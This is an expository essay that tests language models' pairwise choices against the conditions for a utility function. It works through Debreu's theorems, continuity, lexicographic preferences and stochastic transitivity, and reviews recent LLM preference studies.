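# Do a Language Model's Choices Form a Utility Function? Debreu's Conditions as a Test

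## Preferences, utility functions and how a language model is asked to choose

A utility function assigns a number to each option an agent might face, with higher numbers for better options. Economists use these functions to describe consumers' choices. In 1954 the economist Gerard Debreu proved that, under mild assumptions about the set of options, an agent's ordering of them has a utility function if it is complete, transitive and continuous. Since 2025 several research groups have looked for utility functions in the choices of large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

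In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models descriptions of two outcomes at a time and recorded which one each model picked. The outcomes included receiving a kayak, receiving a horse and receiving a cloud storage account with 10 terabytes of space. Suppose a model picks the kayak over the horse, the horse over the storage, and the kayak over the storage. We can then assign numbers to the three outcomes so that the model always picks the one with the higher number, for example 3 for the kayak, 2 for the horse and 1 for the storage.

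If only the last answer were different, so that the model picked the storage over the kayak, no set of numbers would fit its answers. The kayak's number would have to be higher than the horse's, the horse's higher than the storage's, and the storage's higher than the kayak's, which would make the kayak's number higher than itself.

Mark Dean points out in his lecture slides, *A Representation Theorem for Utility Maximization*, that this pattern of answers doesn't violate the textbook consistency conditions on choice, even though no utility function fits it. Those conditions compare what someone picks from a large menu with what the same person picks from a smaller one, and three pairwise answers include no large menu. Anyone who asks only pairwise questions therefore has to check for the cycle directly.

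### Preferences and the numbers that represent them

The standard vocabulary is built on one relation, x ≿ y, which means that the agent considers x at least as good as y. The set of all such facts is the agent's preference relation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* derives the other notions from it. An agent strictly prefers x to y, written x ≻ y, when x ≿ y holds and y ≿ x does not. It is indifferent between them, written x ~ y, when both hold. When neither holds, there is a preferential gap, which differs from indifference because the agent does not rank the two at all.

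A preference relation is complete if, for any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other. It is transitive if x ≿ y and y ≿ z together imply x ≿ z. Transitivity rules out cycles such as the one with the kayak, but it also rules out some patterns that contain no cycle of strict preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an old example with a thousand cups of coffee, where each cup holds one more grain of sugar than the cup before. Nobody can taste one grain, so a drinker is indifferent between any two neighbouring cups, but may clearly prefer the unsweetened cup to the one with 999 grains. No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would have to assign the same number to every cup and also a higher number to the first cup than to the last. So a tester who finds no strict cycles has not shown that a utility function exists.

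A utility function u represents the preference relation ≿ if u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ≿ y. Then x ≻ y exactly when u(x) > u(y), and x ~ y exactly when u(x) = u(y). Such a function is ordinal, meaning that only the order of the numbers matters. Dean illustrates this with three snacks that a chooser ranks first, second and third. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent the ranking, and so do 100, 10 and −100. The numbers 4, 2 and 3 do not, because the third snack gets a higher number than the second. In general, an ordinal utility function is unique up to strictly increasing transformations. This means that if u represents a relation, another function v also represents it if and only if v(x) = T(u(x)) for some strictly increasing function T, one that turns larger numbers into larger numbers.

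From a model's answers, we can therefore learn only how it ranks the options. If it picks the kayak over the horse, its utility for the kayak is higher. But there is no fact about whether it is twice as high, since one valid set of numbers makes it twice as high and another makes it a thousand times as high.

An ordering can express some published results that seem to ignore this limit. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. The options in that experiment were quantities, so "ten of these are as good as one of those" is a statement of indifference between two options, which an ordering can contain. The researchers went beyond the ordering when they fitted a logarithmic curve to fill in quantities between the ones they had asked about.

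### The count that settles the finite case

For a finite list of options there is a simple way to build a utility function, and the lecture slides *Preference and Utility* (2018) give the proof. For each option x, count the options that x is at least as good as, including x itself:

u(x) = the number of options y such that x ≿ y.

The claim is that this count is a utility function exactly when the relation is complete and transitive.

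Suppose a relation is complete and transitive, and x ≿ y. If y is at least as good as some option z, then by transitivity x is at least as good as z too. Every option counted in u(y) is therefore also counted in u(x), so u(x) ≥ u(y).

If x ≿ y fails, completeness gives y ≿ x, so by the previous step y's count includes every option in x's count. It also includes y itself, because completeness gives y ≿ y, while x's count excludes y because x ≿ y fails. Hence u(y) ≥ u(x) + 1, and u(x) ≥ u(y) is false. Together, the two steps show that u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ≿ y.

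Conversely, suppose a function u represents the relation. For any options x and y, either u(x) ≥ u(y) or u(y) ≥ u(x), so the relation is complete. If u(x) ≥ u(y) and u(y) ≥ u(z), then u(x) ≥ u(z), so the relation is also transitive.

With the consistent answers about the kayak, the horse and the storage, the counts are 3, 2 and 1. With the cyclic answers, each outcome is at least as good as itself and one other, so the counts are 2, 2 and 2. Equal counts would mean indifference, but the model was not indifferent. The same error occurs with two options that have a preferential gap between them. Each is at least as good as only itself, so both counts are 1, which wrongly implies indifference. The count can be computed for any finite relation, but it is a utility function only if the relation is complete and transitive.

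Continuity is not needed here. It matters when the options form a continuum, such as amounts of money, and a count may be infinite.

The count needs an answer for every pair, which is impractical for a long list. A list of 500 outcomes, the size Mazeika and colleagues used, has 124,750 pairs, so they asked about only some of them. They began with a random set of pairs in which each outcome appeared equally often and fitted provisional utilities. They then favoured pairs of outcomes that had similar provisional utilities and had rarely come up so far. This is a sensible way to use a limited number of questions, but it means the researchers infer part of the relation from a fitted model instead of observing it.

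### How the question reaches the model

Economists often picture preferences as answers to a questionnaire. Osborne and Rubinstein's *Preferences and utility* (2023) describes one in which the respondent sees every pair of options, x and y, and marks one of three statements for each pair: "I prefer x", "I prefer y", or "I regard them as equally desirable". The respondent cannot answer "I cannot compare these".

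Researchers usually ask a language model to choose between two options. The forced-choice prompt of Mazeika and colleagues tells the model that two options describe observations about the state of the world. It then asks which implied state the model would prefer, lists the two outcomes as "Option A" and "Option B", and instructs the model to reply with only "A" or "B". The model therefore has no way to report that it is indifferent between the outcomes or cannot compare them.

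What happens next is mechanical. A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one. A setting called temperature controls the conversion: the probability of a token with score s is proportional to exp(s/T), where T is the temperature. If only the letters A and B are in play and their scores differ by d, then

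P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T)).

If the score of A is higher by 1, the model prints A about 73 per cent of the time at temperature 1.0 and about 88 per cent at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0 the software takes the top token, so the model prints A every time, even if the scores differ by only 0.01. A test at temperature 0 therefore gives definite answers but doesn't show how close the scores were.

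That is one reason researchers tend to keep the randomness. Mazeika and colleagues asked most of their questions ten times at temperature 1.0. They also swapped the two outcomes between the labels and pooled the answers, because some models tend to pick a particular letter. If a model always answers A, pooling over both orders gives each outcome a share of one half. When the researchers varied the temperature for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the average utilities they fitted hardly changed, with correlations above 0.99. Varying the number of repetitions had a larger effect.

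The result is a choice probability, P(x,y), the probability that the model picks x when offered x and y. A researcher with direct access to the token scores can calculate it without drawing any samples. The theorem above is about a relation that either holds or does not, so deriving that relation from a probability takes further assumptions.

When a model must answer with a single letter, one calculation gives the probabilities of A and B. Many current models write out a chain of reasoning first, and the letter then depends on that reasoning. Two runs of the same question can produce different reasoning and therefore different letters, each with a probability close to 1 once the reasoning is written. The choice probability is an average over all the reasoning the model might have produced. The final letter's probability in one run is a poor guide to that average, so the researcher has to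 run the question many times.

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) let five models reason for up to 768 tokens before answering with a letter. They argue that a single-token answer keeps the model from engaging with the task around the question. When they repeated their two experiments with single-token answers, they found the same qualitative patterns. This gives some support for comparing older studies with newer ones, although the preferred option could still change in many individual pairs.

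### Stated choices and choices with effects

Mazeika and colleagues say that they mainly study stated preferences, which an agent reports when asked, rather than revealed preferences, which an observer infers from what the agent chooses. A model that picks the kayak from their list of outcomes, for example, does not receive one. Many of the outcomes could only be studied this way, because no model or person can choose something like a 10 per cent fall in global poverty from a menu. People also cannot choose much of what they care about. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* gives the example of a man who prefers that no hurricane strikes Puerto Rico.

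Researchers who study language models use "revealed" in two ways. In *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025), a model's stated preferences are the principles it endorses when asked general questions, and its revealed preferences are the decisions it makes in concrete scenarios. One scenario puts the model in control of a runaway trolley. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) objects that such a scenario is still hypothetical, and that the model has little reason to think the trolley exists. The paper counts a preference as revealed only if the choice has consequences for the one who makes it.

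The researchers had each of 20 models name its choice on the first line of its reply and then carry it out. The choice might be between converting 5 or 10 temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius, between two questions to answer, or between two professional tasks from a benchmark called GDPval. All the models ran at temperature 1.0. Nine answered without reasoning first, nine always reason, and two decide when to reason. For the professional tasks, the researchers cut the output off after 300 tokens to save money, but the models had no information about the cutoff when they chose. For the same length of output, models chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, like sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, like inventing metaphors.

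When the model has to do the task it chooses, the options are things it can bring about. It can sort 80 words, and the researcher can see whether it does, but it cannot make global poverty decline. The model still produces the letter on the first line by the same process as when it is only asked, and the only consequence of its choice is having to do the work. It is unknown whether work is a burden to a model; the researchers use the number of tokens as a measure of effort and admit that it is rough. The two designs produce preference relations over different things, so a model could pass the test on one and fail it on the other.

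The answer format also affects how well stated and revealed preferences agree. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which uses "revealed" for choices in concrete scenarios, compares requiring models to pick a side with letting them stay neutral. When models could stay neutral on the abstract questions, their stated rankings matched their forced choices in the scenarios much better. When they could also stay neutral in the scenarios, many did so consistently, and agreement fell to around zero or below. When a model must answer with a letter, the letter alone doesn't show whether it has a strong preference, has a weak one, is indifferent or is uncertain.

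A utility function in this sense is a compact summary of choices, if the choices allow one, so using it doesn't require a view on whether a language model wants anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia treats machines as agents without states of mind, whose preferences an observer can only reconstruct from their choices. Someone who doubts that machines lack states of mind can still accept this method. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) similarly caution that their tools describe a model's observable behaviour and not the mechanism that produces it.

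Debreu's theorem takes the preference relation as given, but a researcher has only a model's answers. Each answer is a letter sampled at random, in response to one of many possible wordings of a question that usually doesn't allow ties. The first question is whether this evidence can test Debreu's conditions, and the second is what follows if they fail. According to coherence arguments, capable AI agents will behave as if they maximise expected utility, the average of the utilities of possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. This is because an agent that does otherwise can fall into a money pump, a series of trades that it accepts one by one and that leaves it worse off by its own preferences. If models choose in cycles or leave some options unranked, either they are exposed to such losses or the arguments need a premise that these models do not meet.

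## Debreu's theorem and what continuity adds

The count that works for a finite list can fail when there are infinitely many options, and some complete and transitive orderings then have no utility function. Economists were slow to notice this. Uyanik and Khan (2021), in *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory*, quote Kenneth Arrow and Frank Hahn, who thought that Herman Wold was the first to see, in the 1940s, that the existence of a utility function requires assumptions. Wold worked with bundles of goods, where each option is a list of quantities. Debreu's 1954 paper, *Representation of a Preference Ordering by a Numerical Function*, allows far more general sets of options, and he remarked that this generality did not make the mathematics harder.

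### What Debreu proved

The theorems rely on a notion of closeness between options. A topology defines closeness by specifying which sets of options are open. Roughly, an open set that contains an option also contains every option close enough to it. A set is closed if the options outside it form an open set. For example, the amounts from 0 to 1, including both ends, form a closed set. Without 0, the set is not closed, because its members 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on get as close as we like to 0, which is now outside the set.

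A preference relation is continuous if, for every option x, the set of options at least as good as x and the set of options at most as good as x are both closed. For a complete relation, this means that strict preferences survive small changes: if y ≻ x, every option close enough to y is also strictly better than x. Suppose that ≿ is complete, transitive and continuous on a set of options X. Debreu proved two theorems:

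1. If X is connected and separable, ≿ has a continuous utility function.
2. If X is second countable, ≿ has a continuous utility function.

X is connected if it cannot be divided into two non-empty open sets with no option in common. The amounts from 0 to 1 are connected, but the amounts from 0 to 1 together with those from 2 to 3 are not. X is separable if it has a countable subset (one whose members we can list one after another) that comes arbitrarily close to every option. The real line is separable because the rational numbers (fractions of whole numbers) are countable and come arbitrarily close to every real number. X is second countable if there is a countable collection of open sets such that every open set is a union of sets in the collection. On the real line, the intervals with rational endpoints form such a collection. Bundles of goods, with the usual distance between them, are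 always second countable, even if the set of available bundles is not connected.

Debreu's 1954 proof had a gap in the step that makes the utility function continuous, which he repaired in 1964 in *Continuity Properties of Paretian Utility*. Take the amounts from 0 to 2, with more always better, and let u(x) = x below 1 and u(x) = x + 1 from 1 upwards. This function represents the ordering, but it jumps from 1 to 2 at x = 1, although the preferences have no break there. We can remove this jump by subtracting 1 from the higher values. But a utility function can have infinitely many such jumps, packed closely together. The 1954 paper stated, but did not fully prove, a lemma that we can always remove all the unnecessary jumps at once without changing the order.

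*Open gaps, metrization and utility* (Herden and Mehta, 1996) shows that the lemma and Debreu's representation theorem each imply the other. *The Existence and Continuity of Utility Functions* (Varma, 1989) takes another route to the result, with a proof of continuity that uses only the order of the real numbers.

### The exact condition

Debreu's conditions are sufficient for a utility function. Another condition, which does not involve topology, is both necessary and sufficient. A complete and transitive relation on X has a utility function if and only if X has a countable order-dense subset. A subset D is order-dense if, whenever x ≻ y, some d in D satisfies x ≿ d ≿ y. For example, if the options are amounts of money and more is better, the rational amounts are order-dense because there is a rational number between any two different amounts. Mandler (2020), in *The lexicographic method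 in preference theory*, calls this equivalence the most important result in utility theory and credits it to Garrett Birkhoff and Debreu, with origins in the work of Georg Cantor.

To see why the condition is sufficient, list the members of D as d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on, and give them the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Then define

u(x) = (the total weight of all dₙ with x ≿ dₙ) + (the total weight of all dₙ with x ≻ dₙ).

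The weights add up to at most 1, so u(x) is never more than 2. This is the count from the finite case, with shrinking weights to keep the total finite. If x ≿ y, transitivity implies that u(x) includes every weight that u(y) includes, so u(x) ≥ u(y). If x ≻ y, there is some d in D with x ≿ d ≿ y, and at least one of these two preferences is strict, since otherwise x and y would be indifferent. If x ≻ d, the weight of d counts in the second total for x but not for y. If d ≻ y, it counts in the first total for x but not for y. In either case, u(x) > u(y).

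For the other direction, suppose that a utility function u exists. For each pair of rational numbers p < q, we choose one option whose utility lies between p and q, if there is one. This gives countably many options, because there are countably many such pairs. If x ≻ y and a third option lies strictly between them, then one of the chosen options does too, because we can find rational numbers p and q between u(y) and u(x), one on each side of the third option's utility. If nothing lies strictly between x and y, then no option has a utility between u(y) and u(x). Different intervals of this kind do not overlap, and each contains a rational number, so there are only countably many. For each interval, we can add one option whose utility is an endpoint.

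### Lexicographic preferences

The standard example of an ordering with no utility function is the lexicographic ordering of the plane. Each option is a pair of real numbers (a, b). The pair with the larger first number is better, and the second number matters only when the first numbers are equal. This ordering is complete and transitive, and an agent with these preferences is never indifferent between two different pairs.

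Suppose that it had a utility function u. For every real number a, the pair (a, 1) is better than (a, 0), so u(a, 1) > u(a, 0), and we can choose a rational number r(a) strictly between the two utilities. Now take any a greater than a′. Since (a, 0) is better than (a′, 1),

r(a) > u(a, 0) > u(a′, 1) > r(a′).

Different real numbers therefore get different rational numbers. This is impossible because the rational numbers are countable and the real numbers are not, so u does not exist.

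With the usual distance on the plane, this ordering is not continuous. The pairs (5.1, 0), (5.01, 0), (5.001, 0) and so on are all better than (5, 1), but they approach (5, 0), which is worse than (5, 1).

The same ordering still has no utility function when we change the topology to make it continuous, so discontinuity alone does not explain the failure. The proof used only pairs whose second number is 0 or 1, so it also covers two parallel lines. On these lines, we can generate the open sets from sets of the form "everything better than x" and "everything worse than x", which makes the ordering continuous. Debreu's theorems do not apply because the set of options is neither connected nor, as Wakker (1988) notes, second countable. The set is separable, so separability alone does not guarantee that a continuous ordering has a utility function.

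The lexicographic ordering has no utility function because it needs a separate interval of utilities for every real value of a, and the real line has no room for uncountably many separate intervals. Textbooks often attribute the failure to the plane having two dimensions and the line of utilities having one, but Mandler shows that this explanation is mistaken. An agent could compare bundles of apples and flour by going through a list of yes-or-no tests, such as "at least 2.5 kilos of apples?", with one test for each good and each rational amount. It prefers the bundle that passes the first test on which the two differ. Two different bundles always differ on some test, so this agent, like the lexicographic one, is never indifferent between them. Yet it has a utility function, which adds 1/3 if the bundle passes test 1, 1/9 if it passes test 2, 1/27 if it passes test 3, and so on. Each weight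 is larger than all the later ones combined, so the first difference determines which bundle has the higher utility, and every point of the plane gets its own number.

The agent with the list of tests also shows that preferences can have a utility function without being continuous, since no continuous function can give every point of the plane a different number. A simpler example uses shares of a company, from 0 to 1. Someone might prefer to own no share but, if they have to own some, want as large a share as possible. The function with u(0) = 2 and u(x) = x for every other share represents these preferences. They are not continuous, because the shares at most as good as 0.5 are those above 0 and up to 0.5, and this set is not closed. It contains shares arbitrarily close to 0 but not 0 itself, which is better than 0.5.

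Debreu's assumptions about the set of options are not necessary either. *Existence of an order-preserving function on normally preordered spaces* gives the example of the real line, ordered by size, with a topology in which every set is open. This space is neither connected nor second countable, yet the ordering has a continuous utility function.

### Options described in text

Researchers present options to a language model as text, and a text is a finite string of tokens from a finite vocabulary. There are finitely many strings of each length, so we can list all texts in order of length, which means the set of texts is countable. As Belavkin (2014) remarks in *Asymmetry of Risk and Value of Information*, any complete and transitive ordering of a countable set has a utility function. We don't need to assume continuity, because the whole set can serve as its own order-dense subset in the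 construction above.

A model's prompt length is also limited, which makes the set of texts finite, so even the simple count would work in principle. But the result does not depend on this limit. It also holds when the texts describe things that could vary continuously, such as amounts of money. A researcher can ask about 5 dollars, 5.01 dollars or the square root of 2 dollars, but most real numbers have no finite description, so no prompt can mention them individually.

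We can apply Debreu's theorem to texts by treating no two of them as close, so that every set of texts is open. Every set is then also closed, so every preference relation is continuous, and a countable set of options is second countable. The theorem therefore applies, but its continuity condition rules out no preference relation. For the condition to rule any out, a researcher has to define closeness by something other than the text itself, such as the sizes of the amounts it mentions.

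Now consider a model that ranks outcomes by the number of lives saved and looks at money only to break ties. Since no amount of money makes up for one life, it might seem that no single scale could hold both. But lives come in whole numbers. Let L be the number of lives saved and D the number of dollars, with D at least 0, and define

u = L + D/(1 + D).

The fraction D/(1 + D) rises with D but never reaches 1. One dollar adds 0.5, and a billion dollars add about 0.999999999. Two lives and a billion dollars therefore have a utility just below 3, while three lives and no money have a utility of exactly 3. The formula represents the ordering. It is also continuous in D, because different numbers of lives are a whole unit apart. The model's ranking therefore has a utility function, even though it implies no price for a life.

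The formula fails if L can be a fraction, such as an expected number of lives. It gives 2.5 for 2.5 expected lives and no money, but 2.9 for 2 lives and nine dollars, so it ranks the option with fewer lives higher. If L could be any real number, the ordering would be fully lexicographic and have no utility function. If L and D are rational, the weighted sum is still a utility function, but it cannot be continuous.

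### Continuity for lotteries

Decision theorists also use "continuity" for a condition on lotteries, meaning options whose outcome depends on chance. Write px + (1 − p)z for the lottery that gives x with probability p and z otherwise. The Archimedean axiom says that if x ≻ y ≻ z, there are probabilities p and q strictly between 0 and 1 such that

px + (1 − p)z ≻ y ≻ qx + (1 − q)z.

In other words, the agent prefers the gamble between x and z to y if x is likely enough, and prefers y if x is unlikely enough. Some writers, including Belavkin, instead require a probability of x at which the agent is indifferent between y and the gamble. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem, which gives the conditions under which an agent maximises expected utility, needs an axiom of this kind along with completeness, transitivity and independence.

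Uyanik and Khan stress that economics uses more than one continuity assumption. Debreu's version relies on a topology on the options, while the Archimedean version relies only on mixing options and on the closeness of probabilities. Both appeared in the same book in 1954. According to the *Review of Thrall, Coombs, Davis (eds.), Decision Processes*, the chapter after Debreu's was by Melvin Hausner, who dropped the Archimedean postulate and proved a representation theorem in terms of vector spaces.

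A preference relation can satisfy Debreu's condition on certain outcomes and violate the Archimedean axiom on lotteries. The model that puts lives before dollars has a complete, transitive and continuous ranking of certain outcomes. Suppose it ranks gambles by the expected number of lives first. Let x be one life saved, y be 100 dollars and z be nothing, so that x ≻ y ≻ z. A gamble that gives x with probability q and z otherwise is preferred to y for every q above 0, even one in a trillion. The Archimedean axiom fails because it requires some q above 0 that makes the gamble worse than y.

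Preferences can also satisfy the Archimedean axiom without being continuous. The investor who ranks a share of 0 first has discontinuous preferences over shares that are certain. If the same investor chooses among gambles by expected utility, with u(0) = 2 and u(x) = x otherwise, the Archimedean axiom holds, as it does for anyone who maximises expected utility. Debreu's continuity does imply the Archimedean axiom when the options are themselves lotteries and lotteries with nearly equal probabilities count as close. As p approaches 1, the lottery px + (1 − p)z then approaches x, so if x is strictly better than y, the lottery must also be better than y once p is large enough.

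The difference matters for coherence arguments, whose conclusion is about expected utility. The life-first model's rule for gambles gives a complete and transitive ordering of every lottery that a text can describe. Because there are only countably many such lotteries, the ordering has a utility function. But that function cannot be an expected utility, because no finite value of a life is large enough to explain the model's choices at every probability. Having a utility function in Debreu's sense is therefore a weaker property than having the expected utility function that coherence arguments are meant to establish.

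### Why a finite number of choices cannot refute continuity

An experimenter can observe only finitely many choices, but continuity is a claim about limits. If a model's choices among a finite set of options, such as portfolios described by their return and risk, fit a complete and transitive ranking, we can number the tested options by rank. We can then give every other portfolio the average of these numbers, weighted by the inverse of its distance from each tested portfolio. The resulting function is continuous and agrees with every observed choice, so some continuous preference relation always fits such data.

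Suppose we ask the investor to compare shares of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. The investor ranks 0 first and, among the rest, prefers larger shares to smaller ones. A continuous utility curve that drops between 0 and 0.001 and then rises fits these answers. If we also ask about 0.0001, a curve with a steeper drop still fits. So no finite series of questions can show that the investor's preferences are discontinuous, even though they are. A finite series also can't establish continuity, because answers that fit a continuous curve also fit preferences that jump somewhere between the tested options.

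Cyclic choices don't change this. They exclude every transitive relation, but a continuous relation need not be transitive, and averaging over pairs of options instead of single options produces a continuous relation that fits the cycle. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, observes that continuity conditions rule nothing out when the collection of options is finite, and cites a theorem by Sydney Afriat that extends the point to an agent choosing bundles of goods at given prices and with a given income. If a finite record of such choices fits some utility function under which every bundle has a better one nearby, it also fits a continuous utility function.

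No finite set of choices among lotteries can refute the Archimedean axiom either, because the averaging method gives a continuous relation on the lotteries, and that relation satisfies the axiom. The life-first model, for example, picks a one-in-a-million chance of saving a life over 100 dollars, then a one-in-a-billion chance, then a one-in-a-trillion chance. An agent that maximises expected utility and values a life at 10¹⁵ dollars would do the same, since a trillionth of that is 1,000 dollars. The answers show only that if the model values a life at some finite sum, and values dollars in proportion to their number, the sum exceeds 100 trillion dollars. Further questions can raise this lower bound but cannot make it infinite.

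Published checks of "continuity" in language models therefore measure something else. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) starts with three portfolios that a model ranks a ≻ b ≻ c. It then moves from c to a in small steps of expected return and risk, and has the model choose between each intermediate portfolio and b. The model passes if it is at most as likely to choose the intermediate portfolio as b at some step, and at least as likely at some step. The paper states that the true condition, an exact point of indifference somewhere on the path, cannot be observed from finitely many comparisons.

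A model could pass this check even if its choices changed abruptly, for instance if it chose b 99 per cent of the time at one step and 1 per cent at the next. A model with continuous preferences could fail it if its point of indifference lay before the first intermediate portfolio or after the last. The check shows whether a model's choice changes at some point on the grid as return and risk change gradually, and the tested models' choices nearly always did. That is useful to know about a system that chooses investments, but it has little to do with whether a utility function exists.

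Tests of the lottery axiom face the same limit, since they can offer a gamble at only a few probabilities. If the model prefers the gamble at all of them, its switching point may lie outside the range tested. By Andrews's account, Tak and colleagues (2026) tested the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, including continuity, and found widespread violations. A continuity violation in such a test can show only that the model did not switch where the researchers expected.

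### When continuity rules out preferential gaps

Continuity still matters for theory, because on some sets of options it constrains the other conditions. Schmeidler (1971), in *A Condition for the Completeness of Partial Preference Relations*, proved that a continuous preference relation on a connected set of options must be complete if it is transitive, reflexive (every option is at least as good as itself) and non-trivial (at least one option is strictly better than another). Continuity here has two parts, which Giarlotta and Watson (2020) set out in *A bi-preference interplay between transitivity and completeness*. For every option x, the set of options at least as good as x and the set at most as good as x are closed, and the set of options strictly better than x and the set strictly worse than x are open. These two parts are equivalent for a complete relation, but they are separate requirements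 if there may be preferential gaps.

The proof uses the fact that, in a connected space, a non-empty set that is both open and closed must be the whole space. Take any x ≻ y, and let A be the set of options z with z ≻ y or x ≻ z. This set is open. Replacing ≻ with ≿ in the definition does not change A. If z ≿ y but not z ≻ y, then z ~ y, so x ≻ z and z is already in A. The case of x ≿ z is similar. So A is also closed and must contain every option, which means that every option is better than y or worse than x.

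Suppose there is a preferential gap between v and w. Then v is either better than y or worse than x. We take the case v ≻ y, since the other is its mirror image. By the result just proved, applied to the pair v ≻ y, w is either better than y or worse than v. The gap rules out the second, so w ≻ y. Let B be the set of options strictly worse than both v and w, which is open and contains y. Again, replacing ≻ with ≿ in the definition of B adds no options. If w ≿ z and z ≿ v, transitivity would give w ≿ v, which contradicts the gap, and the same argument works with v and w exchanged. So B is also closed and must contain every option, including v. But v is not strictly worse than itself, so there can be no gap.

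Suppose a job seeker considers one job at least as good as another when it offers at least as much salary and at least as much annual leave, and leaves all other pairs unranked. A job with a salary of 50,000 and 30 days' leave is then strictly better than one with 40,000 and 30 days. If we shorten the leave in the better-paid job by one minute, the two jobs become unranked. Because such a small change can remove the strict preference, the set of jobs strictly better than the lower-paid one is not open, and this half of continuity fails. The other half holds, since the sets of jobs at least as good and at most as good as any given job are closed.

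How much this counts against preferential gaps depends on whether Schmeidler's conditions are reasonable for an agent with such gaps. *Connected Incomplete Preferences* (2020) calls the conditions "seemingly innocuous", but the job seeker's preferences violate them and are easy to understand. Giarlotta and Watson report that Juan Dubra proved a counterpart of the theorem for lotteries over finitely many prizes, and that Edi Karni found non-standard notions of preference under which incompleteness is compatible with all the continuity properties.

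On a connected set, continuity can also force transitivity. Uyanik and Khan point to a 1941 result by the mathematician Samuel Eilenberg: if a continuous relation on such a set is complete and never indifferent between two different options, it must be transitive. A forced-choice prompt leaves no room for indifference, but Eilenberg's result doesn't guarantee that a model's answers are transitive unless the set of options is connected. Schmeidler's result also needs connectedness. If the options fall into two separate pieces, an agent can rank the options within each piece by size, leave every pair across the pieces unranked, and still meet all of Schmeidler's other conditions. If no two texts in a set are close, each text is a separate piece, so a model can have preferential gaps or choose in cycles on that set without violating continuity.

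## From choice probabilities to a preference ordering

Debreu's 1954 theorems concern a fixed relation, but a language model supplies only choice probabilities, which may change when the researcher rewords the prompt. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) point out in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* that transitivity involves no random variables. A researcher therefore has to decide which probabilities count as a preference before testing whether a model's answers are transitive.

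Economists met the same difficulty with people. In *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, Davidson and Marschak (1958) listed several ways to deal with someone who chooses x over y and soon afterwards y over x. A theorist can call one of the choices an error, deny that the options were the same both times (a dollar now differs from a dollar in ten minutes), or treat every reversal as indifference. But with the last approach, indifference would probably turn up everywhere. It certainly would with a language model, because at temperature 1.0 both letters have some chance of coming out, so enough repetitions of any question would produce both answers.

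Davidson and Marschak preferred to build the probabilities into the theory. Researchers who test language models do the same. Some assume that answers vary because the model occasionally departs from a single ranking, and others assume that the model has a new ranking for each answer.

### One ranking with errors

The simplest rule is that x ≿ y whenever P(x,y) is at least one half. The resulting relation is always complete, because P(x,y) and P(y,x) add up to 1, so at least one of them must be at least one half. This completeness follows from the rule, so it isn't evidence that the model can compare the options.

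The relation is transitive exactly when the probabilities satisfy weak stochastic transitivity: for all options x, y and z,

if P(x,y) ≥ 1/2 and P(y,z) ≥ 1/2, then P(x,z) ≥ 1/2.

*Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) notes this equivalence. By the result for finite lists, weak stochastic transitivity therefore holds if and only if there is a utility function with u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when P(x,y) ≥ 1/2.

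This utility function represents only which option the model picks at least half the time. A share of 51 per cent counts as much as one of 99 per cent, which makes the test sensitive to sampling error. Suppose the true probabilities of choosing x over y, y over z and x over z are all 0.55, so weak stochastic transitivity holds. A researcher who asks each question ten times and takes the majority answer will still find a cycle about one time in ten.

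Statistical tests can account for sampling error. Song and colleagues compute a Bayes factor, which compares how probable the answers are under weak stochastic transitivity with how probable they are if the choice probabilities can take any values. They treat a factor below 0.316 as substantial evidence of intransitivity, one above 3.16 as substantial evidence of transitivity, and anything between as inconclusive. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) offers another method. If the model answers with a single token, the researcher can avoid sampling error by reading the probabilities from the token scores.

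Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, use a condition with an adjustable threshold λ. A model passes if the options have a strict ranking in which P(x,y) ≥ λ whenever x ranks above y. With λ = 1/2, this agrees with weak stochastic transitivity except when there are exact ties. If P(x,y) = P(y,z) = 1/2 and P(x,z) = 1, the ranking x, y, z passes, but weak stochastic transitivity fails because P(z,y) and P(y,x) are both 1/2 while P(z,x) is 0. The coffee cups follow the same pattern, since the drinker is indifferent between neighbouring cups but not between the first and last. Exact ties occur in practice, for example with a model that always answers "A".

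With λ = 0.9, there must be a single ranking of the options such that the model chooses the higher-ranked option in every pair at least 90% of the time. A model that answers by coin toss passes at λ = 0.5 but fails at λ = 0.9.

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, use a similar-looking but much weaker condition, which requires only that if P(x,y) and P(y,z) are both at least 0.9, P(x,z) is too. A model can meet this condition while choosing in a cycle, although they present it as stricter than weak stochastic transitivity. If the model picks x over y, y over z and z over x 80 per cent of the time each, no probability reaches 0.9, so the condition never applies.

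### Rankings drawn at random

Under the mixture model, the agent draws a strict ranking of all the options from a fixed distribution each time it answers, and picks the option ranked higher. It has no single ranking to depart from. P(x,y) is the total probability of the rankings that place x above y. The mixture model suits a language model that reasons before it answers, since different runs may bring up different considerations.

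Every ranking in the mixture is transitive, and this limits the choice probabilities. Give a ranking one point if it places x above y and one point if it places y above z, and take away a point if it places x above z. No ranking can score more than 1, because any ranking that earns both points also loses one. The average score cannot exceed 1 either, which gives the triangle inequality:

P(x,y) + P(y,z) − P(x,z) ≤ 1.

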